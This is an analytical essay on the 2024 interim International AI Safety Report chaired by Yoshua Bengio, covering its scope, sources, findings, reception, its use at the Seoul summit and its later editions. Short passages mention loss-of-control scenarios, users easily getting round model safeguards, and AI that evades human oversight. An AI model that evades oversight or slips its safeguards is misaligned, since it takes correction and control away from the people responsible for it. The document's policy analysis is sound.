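The November 2023 mandate was for one report, to be published before the next summit. By 1 February 2024, when the UK government issued the rules of procedure, the plan had grown to two editions. The first was due in the second quarter of the year, ahead of the summit in South Korea, and the second in the fourth quarter, for the summit in France. This took some pressure off the writers, who could leave anything they couldn't finish by May for the second edition, and Bengio postponed a good deal.

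Bengio and the writers also changed the subject from frontier AI, which the mandate covered, to general-purpose AI. They defined this as AI that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. A model that works in a single field can meet this definition, and one of their examples is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. They kept part of the original scope by focusing on AI at least as capable as the best models of the day, such as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra.

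The new scope probably made it easier to include bias, privacy and jobs, which many participants at Bletchley had wanted on the agenda. But it left out narrow AI, which performs one task or a few similar ones, although such systems already contribute to biased hiring, car crashes and bad medical advice. The interim report attributed this omission to the short timetable. It also left autonomous weapons to other forums and did not try to assess AI's benefits in full. It found too little scientific work on chemical, radiological and nuclear risks to assess them.

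The interim report also left out any detailed discussion of the advantages and disadvantages of releasing models openly. This gap was awkward because LeCun's public quarrel with Bengio was largely about open models.

### Sources, and the companies left out

AI research moves faster than journals do, so the rules allowed sources that had not gone through peer review, provided they were of high quality. The writers gave six signs of quality. A good source:

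- makes an original contribution to the field
- engages with the existing literature and interprets it accurately
- discusses objections to its claims in good faith
- describes its methods and why its authors chose them
- points out its own limitations
- has influenced other scientists

These are sensible criteria, but applying them depends heavily on the writers' judgement, and influence is a doubtful sign of quality in a field with as much publicity as AI. Readers also can't see how well each of the report's more than 800 references met the six criteria. Bengio conceded part of this in a note at the end, writing that the next edition should sometimes be more explicit about how compelling a piece of research is.

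To avoid conflicts of interest, Bengio "intentionally excluded" input from private sector representatives. There was at least one exception, because Japan had nominated Sony's chief technology officer to the advisory panel. The exclusion also limited input from the companies that had driven most of the recent progress, though the writers cited plenty of their published research. Keeping the companies out was still the safer choice for a first edition, because some people already distrusted Bengio as chair, and any sign that OpenAI or Google had helped with the wording would have done lasting damage to the report's reputation.

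Civil society had only a small part in the first edition. Bengio described the organisations consulted as "a very limited set", and the five that the secretariat thanked for comments were all based in the UK.

### The main findings

The writers sorted the risks into three classes:

- **Malicious use** is deliberate harm. The writers found good evidence of scams and of fake sexual images made without the subject's consent, and much less on cyberattacks and biological weapons.
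- **Malfunctions** cause harm that the user did not intend. GPT-4's reported score near the top 10% on a simulated bar exam encouraged some lawyers to use it in practice, and they faced severe professional consequences for its errors, including inaccurate citations. The writers also put bias in this class, along with loss of control, in which society can no longer constrain an AI system even when it is clearly doing harm. There was broad consensus that the systems of 2024 were not capable of that.
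- **Systemic risks** come from widespread adoption. They include job losses, pollution, loss of privacy, copyright infringement, and the failure of many hospitals or banks at once because they all rely on the same few models.

The interim report gave firm figures for past progress in AI, but its writers did not agree on how fast future progress would be. The compute (computing power) used to train the leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, and the amount of training data about 2.5-fold. Algorithmic efficiency, or the performance developers get from a given amount of compute, had improved by a factor of 1.5 to 3 a year. Most of the growth in compute came from companies spending more, since chip performance per dollar improved by only about 30% a year.

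Some experts thought that more compute, with moderate new ideas, could produce AI that matched people at most cognitive tasks. Others thought that the current approach lacked something essential, such as causal reasoning or common sense, which only rare and unpredictable breakthroughs could supply. The interim report presented both positions without endorsing either.

The interim report was more definite about safety methods, finding that "no currently known method provides strong assurances or guarantees" against harm. Developers tested models with spot checks, which often missed hazards, and determined users could usually get round safeguards with low to moderate effort. This finding was uncomfortable for governments that had just agreed at Bletchley to rely on testing, and for Bengio, because the licensing system he favoured depended on proof of safety that, according to his own report,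 nobody could yet give.

### Four judgements checked against late 2026

The writers were describing the AI of May 2024, and some of their judgements went out of date quickly.

The interim report found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks in a way that would favour attackers. Models could hack a highly insecure website on their own, but failed at longer operations that required planning. That assessment of models' abilities no longer holds. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported that Anthropic's model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. The model needed 60 hours to find the attack, which two years of expert review had missed. It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more. *LLMs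 are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) described using the same family of models to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries.

The interim report found no strong evidence that AI gave malicious people more help with biological weapons than the internet did, but noted that nobody had studied whether it helped with practical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) later tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from the models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This supports the 2024 judgement, but only for models from mid-2025. By September 2026, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic was treating a much newer model as having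 reached its lower risk threshold, which covers chemical and biological weapons that are not novel, so the 2024 judgement can't be assumed to hold for the strongest current models.

The interim report said most experts agreed that AI could not develop "entirely novel complex ideas", and of all its judgements this one has aged worst. It had little support even then, since the report's fuller discussion said only that this ability "appears to be limited" and cited a single source. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast deterministic method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. As Scott Aaronson (November 2026) recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The computer scientists had verified, simplified and clarified the result.

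The compute projection is the hardest of the four to check. The interim report projected that, if trends continued, companies would train some models by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times the compute of the largest model published in 2023. Fourfold annual growth over three years would multiply compute by 64, so the projection extended the existing trend with a margin on either side. The largest publicly reported figure for 2023 was about 10²⁵ operations, for Inflection-2, made by Suleyman's company. On that basis, the projected range would be 4 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations.

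But OpenAI had not disclosed the figure for GPT-4, and outside estimates for such models could be wrong by a factor of five, which is more than the gap between the two ends of the projection. Without published totals for the leading models of both years, nobody outside the companies can say exactly where in the range the growth fell, or whether it was in the range at all. Investment did continue. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That money also buys computers for running finished models, so it doesn't reveal the size of any one training run.

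### Ireland's dissent and the chair's own list

The interim report records a differing view from only one member of its advisory panel, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the country's research funder. He thought the general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the report said the future was not predetermined, but thought its language could leave the impression that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take less notice.

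The writers had tried to prevent this reading. They wrote in the conclusion that "Nothing about the future of AI is inevitable", and put nearly the same sentence in the executive summary. Seoighe still had a point. A document that catalogues risks, finds no reliable protection against them and leaves out most of the benefits will sound bleak, and a hopeful sentence at each end does little to change that. But the bleakness came mainly from the report's scope, and softer language would not have removed it.

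He also asked for future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the information people rely on. He wanted them to consider regulation alongside technical fixes, and to explain how human rights assessments could reduce risks before anyone builds or deploys a system. He called the lack of material on such assessments a significant omission. The interim report already covered some of this in its section on disinformation. His request on regulation was harder to meet because the report could not make policy recommendations, although it could describe what a law does.

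Bengio's own list of shortcomings overlapped with Seoighe's in places, but it had more to do with method. For the next edition he wanted:

- a larger body of research, with more concise and nuanced conclusions about it
- evidence from companies and more civil society groups, which he invited by email
- more on the environment and on the "AI divide" between countries that can develop advanced AI and those that cannot
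- a clearer account of which kinds of AI were in scope

### Outside reactions

Most of the praise in the first days came from people who had worked on the report. In the UK government's press release of 17 May, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a senior adviser, called the report "timely and authoritative". Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist at Australia's research agency CSIRO and a member of the panel, called it "brave and insightful". The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin later repeated Fox's praise in a commentary without mentioning her role. The firm also quoted Seoighe's dissent and said the project appeared to be an attempt to copy the IPCC.

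Journalists mostly led with the disagreement among experts. A Canadian Press story carried by the broadcaster CJME opened by saying that experts "can't agree on the risk the technology poses". Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* took the same line, drawing largely on the press release. Hemmadi (2024), in *Bengio’s landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks*, called the report the "world's highest-stakes literature review" but found its concerns "well-worn", which is fair, since its writers had been told to produce nothing new.

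Two days after publication, Aryeh Englander wrote on the forum LessWrong that the interim report was a pretty good summary of the field and about as close to an expert consensus as anyone would probably get. His reading is compatible with the Canadian Press's emphasis on disagreement, because the experts agreed on how little anyone understood about these systems but disagreed about what would happen next.

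### What the Seoul summit did with it

According to the UK government's programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers were to use the interim report in their first session on 22 May to discuss emerging risks, ways to reduce them, and the next steps for the final edition.

On 21 May, leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They mentioned the interim report only in an annex, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), where they said they intended to use assessments like this one to "guide and align" their policies, "where appropriate". This was the strongest endorsement the report received in Seoul, and it came from a small group of mostly rich countries.

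The next day 27 countries and the EU signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The ministers only "note" the publication of the interim report, whereas they "commend" the two host governments in the paragraph before. They also resolve to work together on future reports of this kind. They describe the interim report as a report on frontier AI, although its writers had given up that scope.

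All 27 countries that signed had nominated someone to the advisory panel. The other three countries that had nominated a member, Brazil, China and Ireland, did not sign. China did take part in the day's discussions, according to the UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In the same release, the UK described the report as continuing to "underpin" the countries' shared approach, a stronger claim than the ministers had signed.

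Few, if any, of the decisions made in Seoul seem to have depended on the report's findings. The ministers agreed to work towards thresholds for severe risk, and gave as examples AI that helps people make biological or chemical weapons and AI that evades human oversight. The interim report had found no strong evidence of the biological risk in current systems, and had not assessed the chemical one. The ministers acknowledged a need for more data on certain risks, but wanted to start on practical measures at the same time. This is consistent with the report, which left policymakers to decide how cautious to be when the evidence was unclear, but the ministers could equally have taken this position without it.

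### The editions of 2025 and 2026

The full edition came out on 29 January 2025, a month later than planned under the rules but in time for the Paris summit in February. The number of contributing experts had risen from 75 to 96, according to Mila. The report still covered general-purpose AI and the same three classes of risk, and it still made no policy recommendations.

Bengio also kept his promise to consult more widely. The secretariat collected comments on the full report from civil society and industry leaders around the world, and Bengio and the writers used them "where needed", as the UK government put it. Companies, which had no formal say in the interim edition, could now review the text, but Bengio kept the final decision on it. This was a reasonable compromise, since it let people who knew the models correct mistakes, but it weakened the assurance Bengio had been able to give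 in May 2024 that he had kept the industry out.

The February 2026 edition again covered general-purpose AI and used the same three classes, but it focused on emerging risks, meaning those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. This focus brought the report partway back to the scope that governments had agreed at Bletchley Park.
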